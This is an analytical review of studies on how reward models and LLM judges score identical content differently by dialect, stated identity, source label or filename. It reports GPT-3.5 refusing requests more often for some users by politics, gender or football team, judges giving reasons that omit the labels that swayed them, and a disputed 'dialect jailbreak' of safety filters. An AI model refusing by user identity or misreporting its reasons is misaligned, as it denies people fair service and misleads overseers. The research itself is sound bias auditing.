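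Mire and colleagues suggest that a shortage of AAE in training data partly explains the fall in accuracy. They sampled up to 30,000 entries from each public preference dataset used to train 13 of the models. The average AAE probability for each model's data was between 0.05 and 0.08, about the same as for the standard English answers in RewardBench. AAE is also rare in the much larger datasets on which language models first learn to predict text, and *Dialect vs Demographics* puts it at 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major ones. A shortage would make real AAE harder for reward models to judge, but they have presumably been trained on even less of the spelling that PhonATe produces.

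### The same answer to a question in two dialects

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, avoided converting answers by changing only the question. The questions come from ReDial, a set of about 1,200 reasoning problems that AAE speakers rewrote in AAE. They cover programming, mathematics, logic and planning. Yang gave ten newer reward models each question with its correct answer and calculated

Δr = r(standard question, answer) − r(AAE question, answer)

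where r is the reward model's score. The answer is identical in both terms, so a model that responded only to meaning would have an average gap of zero.

Eight of the ten models had a gap significantly different from zero. Of these, five gave higher scores when the question was in standard English, and three when it was in AAE. The largest gap, for a model the company Skywork built on Qwen 3 8B, works out at about 0.42 in standardised terms, slightly below the smallest difference (0.44) Mire and colleagues found when they compared scores for the same answer in the two dialects.

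The direction of the gap also depended on the subject. Averaged across models, the gap was +0.43 for programming, −0.08 for logic and −0.14 for planning, while the +0.04 for mathematics was not significant. Each of the ten models favoured standard English questions on some subjects and AAE questions on others. The ten models' mean gap of about +0.07 therefore understates the effect of dialect, because gaps in opposite directions partly cancel out. Averages of raw scores also give the most weight to the models with the widest scales.

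Two reward models from the research institute Ai2 had average dialect gaps in opposite directions, although both build on Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B. The gap was +0.41 for the one built on the base version, which was trained only to predict text, and −0.19 for the one built on the version also trained to follow instructions. Yang describes this as instruction tuning reversing the bias, but the comparison isolates instruction tuning only if Ai2 otherwise trained the two reward models in the same way. Either way, knowing a model's developer and size was not enough to predict which dialect would score higher.

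Yang's results show that scores depend on the question's dialect, but they don't show whether rankings of answers do too. With any change to the prompt, a change in one answer's score is weak evidence that the model would rank two answers differently.

To test whether individual words caused the gaps, Yang scored single tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model processes as units. Each token was scored as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Some tokens, such as "lil", occurred only in the AAE texts, and others, such as "regardless", only in the standard English ones. On average, the AAE-only tokens scored higher than the standard English ones in nine of the ten models and very slightly lower in the tenth.

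This result does not show that reward models favor AAE, because the two groups of tokens also differ in meaning. For example, "Calculate", another of the standard-only tokens, is a poor answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. But the result is evidence against the explanation that each AAE word carries a fixed penalty, as in the word-weight classifiers from the toxicity audits. In these reward models, AAE questions sometimes lowered the score even though AAE tokens alone did not.

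Yang also compared AAE with plain misspelling, but only for language models that answer questions. Their accuracy on ReDial fell by 3.09 points when the questions were in AAE, and by 0.04 to 1.23 points when Yang translated the questions or introduced random character errors. Human-written AAE was therefore harder for these models than typos. It is unknown whether the same holds for reward models.

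All this makes it misleading to describe the bias with a single figure. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites the 4-point fall in accuracy as evidence that reward models actively penalise AAE. But accuracy compares two answers in the same dialect. A model that took exactly one point off every AAE answer would show no fall in accuracy at all. The experiments that do compare scores between dialects disagree about the direction. The last three columns count the models with a significant difference either way, or none:

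| Experiment | What was in AAE | Who produced the AAE | Standard higher | AAE higher | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mire and colleagues | Answers from RewardBench | Rules | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Mire and colleagues | Tweets and other texts, no prompt | People | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| Yang | Questions, with the answer unchanged | People | 5 | 3 | 2 |

To learn whether a particular reward model disadvantages AAE, a developer would have to test it on the kind of text it will score.

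### Judgments of the speaker

Stronger evidence of prejudice against AAE comes from prompting language models about the person who wrote a text. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the matched-guise test from sociolinguistics, in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and rate the speakers' traits. They put a text in AAE or standard English into a prompt about its author that never mentioned race, then compared how strongly the model associated each version with adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy". One AAE text begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its counterpart begins "I am so happy".

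When researchers asked GPT-4 openly about African Americans, its top five adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". For writers of texts in African American English (AAE), they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". The researchers conclude that training on human feedback can widen this gap, because models learn to avoid negative statements about a named group but keep their negative associations with its dialect.

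Hofmann and colleagues also found that neither a general bias against dialect nor one against all departures from standard English could explain the associations. The reward model experiments lack a similar control, and Hofmann and colleagues' result can't make up for that because it concerns associations, not scores. A model could associate an answer's dialect with laziness and still score the answer highly, or it could lower the score because of the spelling without associating the writer with any trait.

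### Replying in the user's dialect

The preference for standard English replies to AAE prompts is a fault only if a chatbot should reply in AAE, and researchers disagree about that. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* holds that a model should prefer an AAE continuation after AAE text. Its authors split 17,479 AAE tweets and their standard English translations into openings and continuations, and tested six language models on them. The standard English continuation was more predictable to all six, even after an AAE opening.

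Some of this may have little to do with dialect, because a language model wrote the translations, and machine-written text tends to be predictable to other language models. The models differed more when the researchers asked them to choose a continuation. After AAE openings, Gemma 3 chose the AAE continuation 63.4% of the time, Phi-4 40.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 close to 50%.

The case for matching the user's dialect is strongest when a model completes or edits the user's own writing, because switching to standard English replaces their voice. The paper cites a study in which Black users found such corrections hurtful. The researchers also adjusted the models' internal activations to favour AAE. Three AAE speakers on the research team then compared continuations of 200 AAE texts without knowing which came from the adjusted models. They judged the adjusted version more natural in 63.3% of cases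 and the original in 10.6%.

A reply is different because the chatbot is writing as itself, and AAE speakers do not always want it to use AAE. *Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek et al., 2025) asked 12 university students who regularly use AAE to rate written conversations with chatbots. Nine of the chatbots used AAE, with a light, medium and heavy version from each of three language models, and one used standard English. The standard English chatbot got the best ratings on every trait, with especially large leads on trustworthiness and suitability for its role. The heavy AAE versions did worst.

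The models' poor AAE could explain part of this. The heavy versions averaged more than three respellings per turn, which Finch and colleagues think came across as exaggerated and offensive. Students also said that most of the models sounded like a young man, although the prompts specified a middle-aged woman. But the light versions, which kept respelling to a minimum, also scored below standard English. In a separate test of spoken chatbots with eight students, the most successful version read standard English text in an African American accent. Both groups of students were small, and they rated other people's conversations rather than having their own.

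In a larger survey, preferences depended on the setting. For *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) asked 104 Black Americans which variety of English an AI system should use in seven situations. They could choose always standard English, always AAE, automatic matching, a switch that the user controls, or no preference. Standard English and the switch were the most popular choices overall. People preferred standard English for email and other formal uses, and were more open to automatic matching for text message completion.

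In the same study, 228 Black Americans rated AAE from three language models and from real people, without knowing which was which. They found the models' AAE about as authentic as transcripts of interviews with Black Americans. But the models may have overdone the dialect. On a scale from −2 to 2, agreement that a text contained features of AAE averaged 1.18 for GPT-4o mini and only 0.18 for the real interviews. On average, participants agreed very slightly that Llama 3's continuations of tweets sounded like mockery.

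Given these preferences, a standard English reply to an AAE prompt is often defensible, so the third result of Mire and colleagues is not clear evidence of error. A reward model that always favoured standard English would suit most of the people surveyed when the task was a work email, but not those who had switched the chatbot to AAE. Prompts that explicitly ask for a reply in AAE would be a clearer test, provided AAE speakers wrote the answers, because scoring good AAE lower would then go against the user's request. Neither Mire and colleagues nor Yang tested such prompts.

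## Statements of identity attached to the same answer

Rewriting an answer in another dialect changes much of its wording, so several things could explain a change in score. Kumar and colleagues instead put a short statement of identity in front of an answer and left the rest unchanged. For gender, they compared "I am a woman", "I am a man" and no prefix. For race, they compared "I am black", "I am white", "I am hispanic" and no prefix.

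The prefix is part of the answer, so it describes the person answering rather than the person who asked. Such a prefix is plausible in a comment on an advice forum, but false if a chatbot writes it.

### Reward models trained on one community's votes

Kumar and colleagues trained their own reward models, many of them on votes from a single Reddit community. The four communities were legaladvice, askacademia, askhr (questions about human resources) and explainlikeimfive (simple explanations of hard topics). The votes come from a public dataset, released by Stanford, that pairs comments on the same post. According to Stanford, earlier comments tend to collect more votes because more people see them, so a comment counts as preferred only if it scored higher and was not posted earlier than the other. The legaladvice set has 23,287 such pairs, and the other three have between 9,331 and 35,253.

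A reward model trained on legaladvice learns what that community votes for, which may not be the best legal advice. Voters also see the current score, and a high score attracts more votes. Stanford warns that a model trained on one community predicts votes poorly in an unrelated one, so comparing several communities can show whether a reaction to a statement of identity occurs in only one.

Kumar and colleagues trained other reward models on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which people compared answers written by a language model.

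These reward models read the question and both answers together, whereas most score each answer separately. Kumar and colleagues scored every pair in both orders and counted an answer as the winner if the score was higher with that answer first. Scoring both orders removes any advantage from position, but each input still contains the two prefixes side by side, which may make their difference more prominent.

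### Two measures of a prefix's effect

The first measure, win-rate deviation, compares an answer with itself. The two copies carry different prefixes, p₁ and p₂:

win-rate deviation = (share of comparisons won by the copy with p₁) − 0.5

A model that ignored the prefixes would have a deviation of zero. The largest possible deviation is 0.5 in either direction.

The second measure, accuracy deviation, uses two different answers, one of which received more votes:

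accuracy deviation = (accuracy with p₁ on the better answer and p₂ on the worse) − (accuracy with no prefixes)

Suppose a reward model picks the better answer to 80 of 100 questions when the answers have no prefixes. When it compares copies of the same answer, the "woman" copy beats the "man" copy 90 times out of 100, so the win-rate deviation is 0.4. With "man" on the better answers and "woman" on the worse ones, it picks the better answer only 70 times, so the accuracy deviation is −10 points.

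The win rate can make a tiny effect look large. If the copy with "I am a woman" always scores 0.01 higher than the other copy, the sigmoid formula gives it a preference probability of only 50.25%, but it still wins every comparison because the copies are otherwise identical. The accuracy test measures whether the effect is large enough to change rankings when the answers differ in quality. A shift of 0.01 would reverse almost no rankings in that test.

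### The legaladvice results

Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta, reached 79.05% accuracy as a reward model after training on legaladvice votes. The table compares each prefix with no prefix. Its last two columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when only one of the two answers has the prefix.

| Prefix | Wins against the same answer without it | Prefix on the better answer | Prefix on the worse answer |
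|---|---|---|---|
| "I am a woman" | 98.8% | +9.0 | −18.0 |
| "I am a man" | 93.0% | +1.6 | −3.7 |
| "I am black" | 99.4% | +8.0 | −15.2 |
| "I am hispanic" | 94.7% | +7.3 | −11.6 |
| "I am white" | 90.6% | +0.8 | −4.7 |

All the prefixes have win rates above 90% between identical answers, but they differ in how often they outweigh a difference in quality. The "man" prefix seldom does, while adding the "woman" prefix to the worse answer cuts accuracy from 79% to 61%.

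The two accuracy changes give an estimate of the size of the "woman" effect. If the prefix raises every answer's score by roughly the same amount, it reverses only those rankings in which the score gap is smaller than that boost. About 18% of pairs were ranked correctly with a gap that small, and about 9% were ranked wrongly, so the boost would be big enough to decide roughly a quarter of all pairs.

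When both answers had the same prefix, accuracy changed by less than half a point, so the model could evidently still compare them. The problem arose only when the prefixes differed.

Comparing an answer that has an identity prefix with one that has none doesn't isolate the effect of identity, because the prefix also adds a first-person sentence. Kumar and colleagues did not test a neutral opening such as "I am left-handed", and all five identity prefixes beat no prefix, so the model may partly have been rewarding a personal opening. Comparing two prefixes with each other avoids this problem, and the effect is still large. The model scored the "woman" copy of an answer above the "man" copy 90.5% of the time. It preferred the better of two different answers about 85% of the time when "woman" was on the better answer and "man" on the worse, and 70% when the prefixes were swapped. For "black"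 and "white", the corresponding accuracies were 86% and 69%.

Kumar and colleagues also report an average accuracy deviation for each model. For this model, the average across the gender prefixes is 5.3 points, but that includes the cases where both answers had the same prefix or neither had one. Without those cases, it is 7.9 points.

The worst result came from askhr, where prefixes otherwise had less effect than in the other communities. With "man" attached to the better answer and "woman" to the worse, the model built on Llama 2 7B was right 47.08% of the time, slightly below chance.

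### Which identities the models favour

The direction was largely the same in all four Reddit communities, so the preference is not specific to legaladvice. Answers with "woman" ranked above those with "man" or no prefix, and the order for race was usually black, hispanic, white, then no prefix. This contrasts with the more familiar finding that models favour men and white people. Voters favouring their own group does not obviously explain it, since Reddit's users are disproportionately male, though Stanford has no figures for individual communities. Kumar and colleagues did not trace the preference to particular comments, so its cause is unknown.

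Reward models trained on Anthropic's data favoured answers without a prefix. Much of this preference seems warranted, because a chatbot that introduces itself as a woman is saying something untrue. That doesn't justify differences between the prefixes, though, and these models tended to favour "white" over "black". The prefixes changed accuracy by around 10 points on average on the full Anthropic dataset, but by much less on the part about avoiding harm.

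To find out where the preferences came from, Kumar and colleagues tested the language models before any reward training. They asked each model which of two responses was better and compared the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2". At this stage, the models' preferences differed. For example, Flan-T5-Large strongly preferred "white" to "hispanic", while Falcon-7B had the opposite preference. After training on Reddit votes, all the models favoured "woman" and "black".

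This convergence suggests that the preference data is the cause, although the researchers also measured preferences differently before and after training. A question about "Response 1" and "Response 2" may bring out biases that a trained scoring layer would not show. The contrast between the two datasets is stronger evidence, because the same language models ended up with different preferences depending on which dataset they were trained on.

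The starting model can still matter. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on identical data, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They then scored single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively higher, while Gemma-based models favored words about relationships, such as "love". The gap narrowed early in training and then levelled off. Removing most of it took about 100,000 preference pairs, far more than any of the four Reddit communities supplied. The study measured words about values, so it does not contradict the convergence on identity prefixes, but reward models trained on the same votes may still disagree on other things.

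Kumar and colleagues also suggest that larger models are less affected by the bias. They tested only one larger model, Llama 2 13B, and its average accuracy deviation for race on legaladvice was higher than that of Llama 2 7B (7.7 points compared with 5.4).

The preference for "woman" also does not hold for reward models in general. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) compared scores for sentences identical except for their gendered words. The five reward models it studied closely were not all biased in the same direction. Across 24 models, performance on a standard benchmark was almost uncorrelated with the size of the gender bias (−0.09). *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that naming an author's gender had almost no effect on LLM judges.

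### Identity in the question

A chatbot's user is more likely to mention their own identity than to receive an answer that opens with a statement of identity. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this more realistic case in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a person was black or white, or female or male, and kept the pairs where this difference should not affect the answer. They then scored the same answer under both prompts with a recent reward model that Skywork built on Qwen 3 8B.

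The answer scored higher under the "white" prompt in 69.0% of comparisons and under the "male" prompt in 73.8%. The average differences were 0.243 and 0.236 on the model's own scale. The models trained on Reddit votes showed the opposite pattern, but the two results do not conflict because the reward model and the place where the identity appears are both different.

Raising the score of every answer to one prompt by the same amount may do little harm, because the training method that Demir and colleagues used compares only answers to the same prompt.

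Some of the shift did depend on the answer, however. Answers that a chatbot had written for the "white" prompt gained 0.331 when the reward model scored them under that prompt instead of the "black" one. Answers written for the "black" prompt gained only 0.153. If c is the general advantage of the "white" prompt and b is a bonus for matching an answer to its original prompt, then

c + b = 0.331 and c − b = 0.153

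This gives c ≈ 0.24 and b ≈ 0.09. For gender, the bonus was about 0.15. The bonus affects training because it rewards the chatbot for tailoring answers to race or gender even where neither should matter. These answers had no gendered or racial words for the researchers to swap, so the reward model must have been responding to something subtler.

Reward models may also fail to use identity when they are supposed to. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) prompted reward models with a group's identity to see whether their scores would move towards that group's preferences. Elle found no evidence that this steered the models away from their existing biases.

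### Training with random prefixes

As a remedy, Kumar and colleagues added three copies of each training pair, drew a random prefix for each answer, and kept the original label. A prefix then appears on better and worse answers about equally often, so it no longer helps to predict the votes.

The loss function shows why this should work. Take two answers that would otherwise score the same, and suppose that "woman" in the prefix adds 2 points to an answer's score. The loss is 0.13 when the prefix is on the preferred answer and 2.13 when it is on the rejected one, for an average of 1.13. A model that ignored the prefix would have a loss of 0.69 in both cases. Reacting to the prefix therefore raises the loss more when it is on the rejected answer than it lowers the loss when it is on the preferred one.

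In tests with Llama 2 7B, the extra data greatly reduced accuracy deviations and barely changed accuracy on ordinary pairs. Preferences for one identity over another fell close to zero. Training with gender prefixes also reduced the effect of race prefixes, and vice versa, though less than training with the matching prefixes did.

However, the retrained models clearly preferred answers with no prefix. Kumar and colleagues interpret this as the models getting better at telling necessary information from extraneous information. But by their own standard, an unbiased model would choose each copy half the time, and the retrained models disadvantage anyone who mentions their race or gender. The disadvantage is probably small, since accuracy hardly changed, and the win rate may again exaggerate it.

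The method assumes that a statement of identity never changes which answer people would prefer. That is reasonable for a question about a parking fine. But if someone on askacademia asks how women are treated in a particular field, readers can infer from "I am a woman" that an answer may come from experience. Keeping the old label for every random prefix trains the reward model to ignore that information too.

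Demir and colleagues' prompts give some idea of how often identity can matter, although there it belongs to a person in the question. A language model sorted 2,582 pairs of prompts under rules that the team had developed with experts:

| Should the answer depend on race or gender? | Pairs | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1,737 | 67% | Cooking instructions |
| Yes | 379 | 15% | A list of notable female or male filmmakers |
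| Either is acceptable | 466 | 18% | Advice before a blind date |

The shares depend on which prompts the researchers chose, so they are not estimates for everyday use, and some of the labels are debatable. Still, a single rule would be wrong for a sizeable minority of these prompts. Demir and colleagues applied their correction, which changes how a chatbot is rewarded during training, only to pairs in the first row. When they trained on a mixture of all three kinds of pairs, restricting the correction in this way preserved the quality of answers that ought to depend on identity.

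### Refusals that vary with the user

An earlier experiment tested whether a chatbot refuses some users more often than others. It measured the chatbot's replies, not the output of a reward model or safety classifier. A refusal can come from a separate guard model or from the chatbot's own training, and an outsider usually can't tell which.

Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, sent more than 225,000 requests to GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. Each conversation began with a short biography of an invented user, followed by a request that the chatbot sometimes refused. GPT-4o, another language model, labelled each reply as a refusal or an answer.

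The clearest differences were between conservative and liberal users. GPT-3.5 refused requests for conservative arguments or policies 44% of the time for conservative users and 76% for liberal users. It refused requests for liberal arguments or policies 68% of the time for conservatives and 40% for liberals. These gaps are probably larger than in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only requests that GPT-3.5 had refused for some users and answered for others.

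GPT-3.5 also refused requests for restricted information, such as how people cheat on tests, more often for women than for men and more often for Asian-Americans than for other groups. This evidence is weaker because some of the gaps could come from other details in the biographies. GPT-3.5 had written the biographies in sets of five, and refusal rates for restricted information differed significantly even between two sets describing people of the same race. In addition, only the women's biographies mentioned gender explicitly.

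GPT-3.5's refusal rate varied even with a user's favourite American football team. It refused fans of the Los Angeles Chargers more often than fans of the Philadelphia Eagles, by 5 percentage points for restricted information, 7 for conservative requests and 10 for liberal ones. The Chargers had the highest refusal rate of any team, and singling out the extreme among so many teams tends to exaggerate differences. A correlation of 0.42 across teams is more convincing. The more conservative a team's real fans were, the more GPT-3.5's refusals to users who supported that team resembled its refusals to openly conservative users. Li and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model inferred users' politics from the team they supported.

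*Dialect vs Demographics* compared stated identity with dialect, also in models' replies. Haq and Saldías asked two newer models to respond in one sentence to fragments such as "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of". In some conditions, a profile described the user as a Black, White or Singaporean man and a sales executive. In others, there was no profile, and the instruction was in AAE, Singaporean English or standard English.

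Gemma 3 12B was the only model that ever refused. Changing "White" to "Black" in the profile raised its probability of refusing by 7.5 percentage points, but it rarely refused when the instruction was in African American English (AAE). The paper calls this a "dialect jailbreak", in which dialect does not trigger safety filters that react to explicit statements of race.

The counts suggest a simpler explanation, which is that removing the profile was enough to make refusals rare. About 98% of the refusals were what the paper calls soft refusals, such as asking for the full prompt, which is a natural response to an unfinished sentence. There were 630 of these with the "Black" profile, 116 with the AAE instruction, and 95 with a standard English instruction and no profile. AAE therefore did not reduce them further, though Singaporean English may have, with only 16. The dialect instructions were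 also artificial, and the fragment itself was not in dialect.

The difference between the "Black" and "White" profiles is harder to dismiss, because those two prompts differed by only one word. But a request for the full prompt is weak evidence of a safety filter. There were only 38 outright refusals, and they were most common with the "White" profile.

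## Source labels on texts graded by language models

Changing only the stated source is the cleanest way to test whether a judge treats identical text differently. It avoids the translation errors possible in dialect pairs and the extra sentence that identity prefixes add to the judged text. Whether the source is relevant still depends on the question put to the judge, which varied widely between experiments.

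### Agreement with political statements

Germani and Spitale (2025) ran the largest experiment, reported in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*. They asked four models for the right position on 24 topics, including vaccination mandates, media freedom and Taiwan's sovereignty. The models were OpenAI's o3-mini, xAI's Grok 2, Deepseek Reasoner from China and Mistral Large from France. Each wrote 50 one-paragraph statements per topic, 4,800 in total.

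The same four models then rated their agreement with every statement from 0 to 1 under ten conditions. One condition gave no source. The others attributed the statement to "a person", to a person from China, France or the US, to an unnamed language model, or to one of the four models by name and country. This produced 192,000 ratings.

When statements had no source label, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of rater and writer, and mostly around 95%. The models therefore shared most positions, whatever country they came from. The main exception was Taiwan's sovereignty, where Deepseek's average agreement with Grok 2's statements was only 56%.

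Attributing a statement to an unnamed language model barely changed the ratings. Average agreement fell by 0.85 points for Mistral, 0.53 for Deepseek and 0.34 for Grok 2, and rose by 0.60 for o3-mini. The label "a person from China" had a much larger effect, lowering Deepseek's average across all topics by 6.18 points, the largest fall among the four models. The table gives the falls on politics and international relations, which covered Taiwan and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza.

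| Rating model | Fall in agreement with "a person from China", compared with no label |
|---|---|
| Deepseek Reasoner | 24.43 points |
| Grok 2 | 14.22 points |
| Mistral | 4.51 points (not significant) |
| o3-mini | 2.64 points |

These three topics make up an eighth of the statements, so they account for about 3.1 points of Deepseek's 6.18-point average fall in agreement. Its agreement fell by an average of about 3.6 points on the other 21 topics, so the effect extended beyond geopolitics, but it was uneven. Deepseek's agreement fell by 23.19 points on Ukraine but rose by 1.17 on Gaza. Since the average fall across the three topics was 24.43 points, its agreement on Taiwan must have fallen by about 51. Germani and Spitale saw no such effect on environmental topics.

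The models' explanations suggest that this pattern arose because some statements did not fit the positions the models associated with the author's country. Deepseek rated a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and at 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese author would be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2 rated a statement supporting universal public healthcare at 95% when it was attributed to "a person" and at 0% when it was attributed to "a person from the USA", on the grounds that the proposal did not match the American system.

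Germani and Spitale infer that the models judged a statement by whether it fit the position they associated with its stated author. If so, the models were partly rating how typical the statement was of that author instead of how far they agreed with it. The paper's term "anti-Chinese bias" would then be somewhat misleading, because a Chinese source label might raise agreement with a statement that follows Beijing's line. Comparing the label's effect on statements for and against that line would test this.

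The high starting point also affects the averages. When agreement is already 95%, a label can raise it by at most 5 points but lower it by up to 95, so a label that pushed ratings up as often as down would still lower the average.

### Labels on competing texts

Many LLM judges choose the better of two texts instead of giving a score. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash make such choices and briefly explain them. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations from Reddit's explainlikeimfive community, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. Sentences below each pair attributed each text to a human author, a human expert, a large language model or an unknown source. The researchers then swapped the labels and asked again.

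They call their main measure the verdict shift rate and define it as the share of verdicts that change after the swap. But the figures they report are differences between two shares:

verdict shift rate = (share of pairs won by the first text when it has label A and the second has label B) − (the same share after the swap)

For example, GPT-4o chose the first explanation 62% of the time when it was labeled "expert" and the second was labeled "unknown", and 44% of the time when the labels were swapped. The verdict shift rate is therefore 18 points, which is the net change and not the share of verdicts that flipped.

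Swapping the labels also removes the effect of position. GPT-4o chose the first story 78% of the time when it was labeled "human" and the second was labeled "language model", and 62% of the time after the labels were swapped. Only the 16-point difference comes from the labels, so the 78% figure alone would overstate GPT-4o's preference for stories labeled "human". GPT-4o evidently also favored whichever story came first, or the first stories happened to be better.

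| Texts | Judge | Human over unknown | Human over language model | Language model over unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | GPT-4o | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Explanations | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Stories | GPT-4o | 14 | 16 | 4 |
| Stories | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 22 | 5 |

Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that judges rank sources in the order expert, human, language model, unknown. All twelve shifts in the table fit this order, which is decent evidence for the last three places, although many of the shifts are too small to be convincing individually. With 100 pairs, a 4-point shift is a net change of four verdicts. Even if none had changed in the opposite direction, a four-to-zero split would occur by chance one time in eight. The evidence for ranking experts first is weaker because it comes only from GPT-4o's verdicts on explanations, where "expert" had an 18-point advantage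 over "unknown" and "human" had a 7-point advantage. The researchers never used the "expert" and "human" labels on the same pair.

The other measure, the cue acknowledgment rate, is the share of explanations that mention the label as a reason for the verdict. It was zero in every condition. The explanations cited qualities such as clarity and completeness instead, so someone who read only the explanations would not have known that the labels affected the verdicts.

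*The Judge Who Never Admits*, a larger experiment by some of the same researchers, used six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Verdicts shifted by an average of about 23 points for stories and 18 for explanations, ignoring direction, but the effects varied widely. Labelling one author "educated" and the other "uneducated" shifted verdicts on stories by 41 points on average, and by 74 for Qwen3 235B. Labels dating one story to 2025 and the other to 1950 shifted Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts by 71 points towards the newer one. Gender labels shifted verdicts by only −6 to +4 points, with no consistent direction.

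Some judges mentioned the labels, despite the paper's title. On average, judges acknowledged them 2% of the time for stories and 10% for explanations, and Qwen3 235B mentioned education in 76% of its reasons on explanations. Mentioning a label was also poor evidence that it had influenced the verdict. Qwen3 235B referred to the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons on explanations, yet swapping those labels moved its verdicts by only 3 points.

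The instructions may have discouraged judges from mentioning labels. The prompt for explanations asked which response was better "considering correctness and clarity", then asked for a brief reason. A judge that followed these instructions would write about correctness and clarity whether or not the label had affected its choice.

### Renaming a file

A source label can be implicit, as in a filename. In 2026, leading economics journals began using an AI tool called Refine.ink to check the technical quality of papers before publication. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) tested whether a filename alone could change an LLM judge's assessment. Popov preregistered the hypotheses and analysis, which made it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

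Popov used four of his own texts that had never been online: an overview of junior chess in Wales, an assignment for a teaching certificate, a model answer to an exam question about the economist Cournot, and part of an unfinished book. He asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to grade the writing quality from 0 to 10, to one decimal place, without comment. He used six filenames. One was "Document.md", and the other five added "from" and a name: Sergey (Popov's own first name), Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

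Each judge graded every combination of document and filename 152 times, for a total of 10,944 marks. Repeated marks for the same document and filename varied considerably. For Sonnet, 95% of them fell between 0.52 below and 0.72 above their average.

Popov reports comparisons between groups of filenames. Working back from these gives each name's average effect relative to the plain filename:

| Judge | Sergey | Chen | The judge's own family | The two rival families |
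|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.12 | +0.12 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.25 | +0.20 | +0.18 | +0.28 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.09 | +0.03 | −0.13 | −0.18 |

All three judges gave higher marks to files with a person's name than to the plain file. The judges did not consistently favor their own model families, and "Chen" scored at most 0.05 points below "Sergey". Sonnet's average for the three model names was the same as for "Sergey", about a quarter of a point above the plain file. Popov describes Sonnet as preferring model names to human names, but that comparison combined "Sergey" with the plain filename.

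A quarter of a point is small on a scale of 0 to 10, but every mark the judges gave was between 2.5 and 6.8. Sonnet gave one of three marks (3.5, 4.5 or 5.8) 76% of the time, so a small change in its average could come from large changes in a few marks. For example, giving 5.8 instead of 4.5 in 15% of runs would raise the average by about 0.2. An author whose paper the judge grades once would then usually see no difference, but would occasionally see a difference of 1.3 points.

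### Averages that hide opposite effects

The effects on some individual documents are also much larger than the averages. The next table gives each document's average difference in mark between two filenames or groups of filenames.

| Document | Sonnet: own family minus rivals | Sonnet: Chen minus Sergey | Argon: Chen minus Sergey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching assignment | −0.09 | −0.21 | −0.11 |
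| Book | −0.56 | +0.07 | −0.35 |
| Chess | −0.49 | −0.28 | +0.01 |
| Exam answer | +0.75 | +0.22 | +0.24 |
| Average | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

On average, Sonnet scored files with "Claude" in the name 0.10 points lower than files with a rival's name. Only the teaching assignment had an effect close to that average. The "Claude" name raised the exam answer's score by three quarters of a point and lowered the book's by more than half a point. The average size of the effect, regardless of direction, was 0.47 points.

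Opposite effects cancel here, just as opposite flips make a net shift smaller than a flip rate. Each effect is an average over many runs, so the opposite signs are not just noise. An audit that reported only averages across texts would find almost no difference between "Chen" and "Sergey" for Argon, although "Chen" would lower the book's score by a third of a point and raise the exam answer's by a quarter.

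The largest gap in marks between any two filenames on the same document was 0.39 points for Sol, 0.85 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Argon, and the document was the book in all three cases. Sonnet's gap is about 44% of the difference between its average marks for the best and worst documents. These gaps are the largest from many comparisons, so they overstate the typical effect.

To measure how much of the filename effect was consistent, Popov split it into two parts:

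effect of a filename on a document = its average effect across documents + a part specific to that document

He then calculated the first part's share of the total variance. A share of 100% would mean that each filename changed every document's mark by the same amount. The estimates were 57% for Sol, 19% for Sonnet and 62% for Argon. Four documents are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% interval for Sonnet ran from about 10% to 88%.

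A second preregistered study therefore used 90 texts. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each wrote one text for each of 30 briefs, covering academic writing, general essays and reports. Each of the three judges graded every text 12 times under each of eight filenames, including two new ones, "v2" and "Catherine". The consistent share was almost unchanged, at 64% for Sol, 18% for Sonnet and 63% for Argon, and Sonnet's interval narrowed to 13–26%. The dependence on the document is therefore not limited to Popov's own four texts.

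In this study, all three judges marked files with a model's name below those with a human name, by 0.11 to 0.13 points on average. Sonnet had shown no such average difference in the first study. Who had actually written the text had a larger effect. Under the plain filename, Sol gave its own writing 0.34 points more, and Argon 0.55 more, than Popov's statistical model predicted from each judge's strictness and each writer's quality. Sonnet gave its own writing 0.28 points less than predicted. Labelling a judge's own text with its own name instead of a rival's added only 0.02 points for Sol and 0.16 for Argon, and had no clear effect for Sonnet.

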